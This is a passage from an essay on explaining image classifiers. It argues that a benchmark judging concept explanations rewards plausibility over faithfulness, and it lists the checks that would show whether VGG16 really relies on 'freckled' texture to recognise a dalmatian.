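The more serious limit is that the judges can't tell whether a concept affected the prediction. They receive the picture, the classes, the concepts and the weights, but have no access to the classifier. Their instructions list "faithfulness" as a criterion, but define it as whether the weights reflect plausible importance. Replacing a model's explanation with a sensible one written by hand might well raise the score.

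### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is plausible if it seems reasonable to people and faithful if it reflects how the classifier works, and it can be either without the other. "Basketball, because of the jerseys" is less plausible than "basketball, because of the ball", but it is better supported for Inception-V3. A benchmark that rewards plausibility would score the ball explanation higher. It would also penalise a faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on a hospital's label or a photographer's watermark, even though people most need explanations in such cases.

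Karadag and colleagues acknowledge that a top ranking doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Their benchmark is still useful for comparing how clear and relevant explanations seem to readers. But an unfaithful explanation does more harm when readers find it convincing, so plausibility is worth measuring only after faithfulness, or at least together with it.

### What "dalmatian, because freckled" would need

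Gu and Tresp's explanation for the dalmatian sounds reasonable, apart from the choice of "freckled" over "spotted". To accept it as a reason for VGG16's prediction, one would want to see the following:

1. **The vector finds freckled surfaces.** It should do so in pictures that weren't used to build it, including ordinary photographs of animals and objects. The score should be one that falls when labels are missing or wrong.
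2. **The word survives a change of example images.** A second set of freckled pictures should again make "freckled" the closest texture to the dalmatian.
3. **The vector doesn't stand for skin.** Many freckled things are human faces, so the vector should also respond to freckled fruit or eggs, and not to clear skin.
4. **Removing it lowers the "dalmatian" score.** The fall should be larger than for a random direction or for other textures, especially "dotted" and "polka-dotted", and it should appear in more than one layer.
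5. **Editing the dog has the same effect.** Painting out the spots should lower the score, and painting similar spots on a plain white dog should raise it. Outlines of the same size and colour, without the pattern, would serve as a control.
6. **The procedure works where the cause is known.** It should report spots for a network trained to rely on them and stay silent about them for one trained to rely on shape.

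Gu and Tresp's retrieved pictures are part of the evidence for the first item. The closest evidence for the other items is Visual-TCAV's result for the ox mislabelled as a dalmatian. That result supports the idea that spots matter to at least one ImageNet network, but it concerns a different word and a different method. If "dotted" did as well as "freckled" on the fourth item, the accurate explanation would be "dalmatian, because of some kind of small dark marks", and the reader would learn nothing about VGG16 from the choice between the two adjectives.
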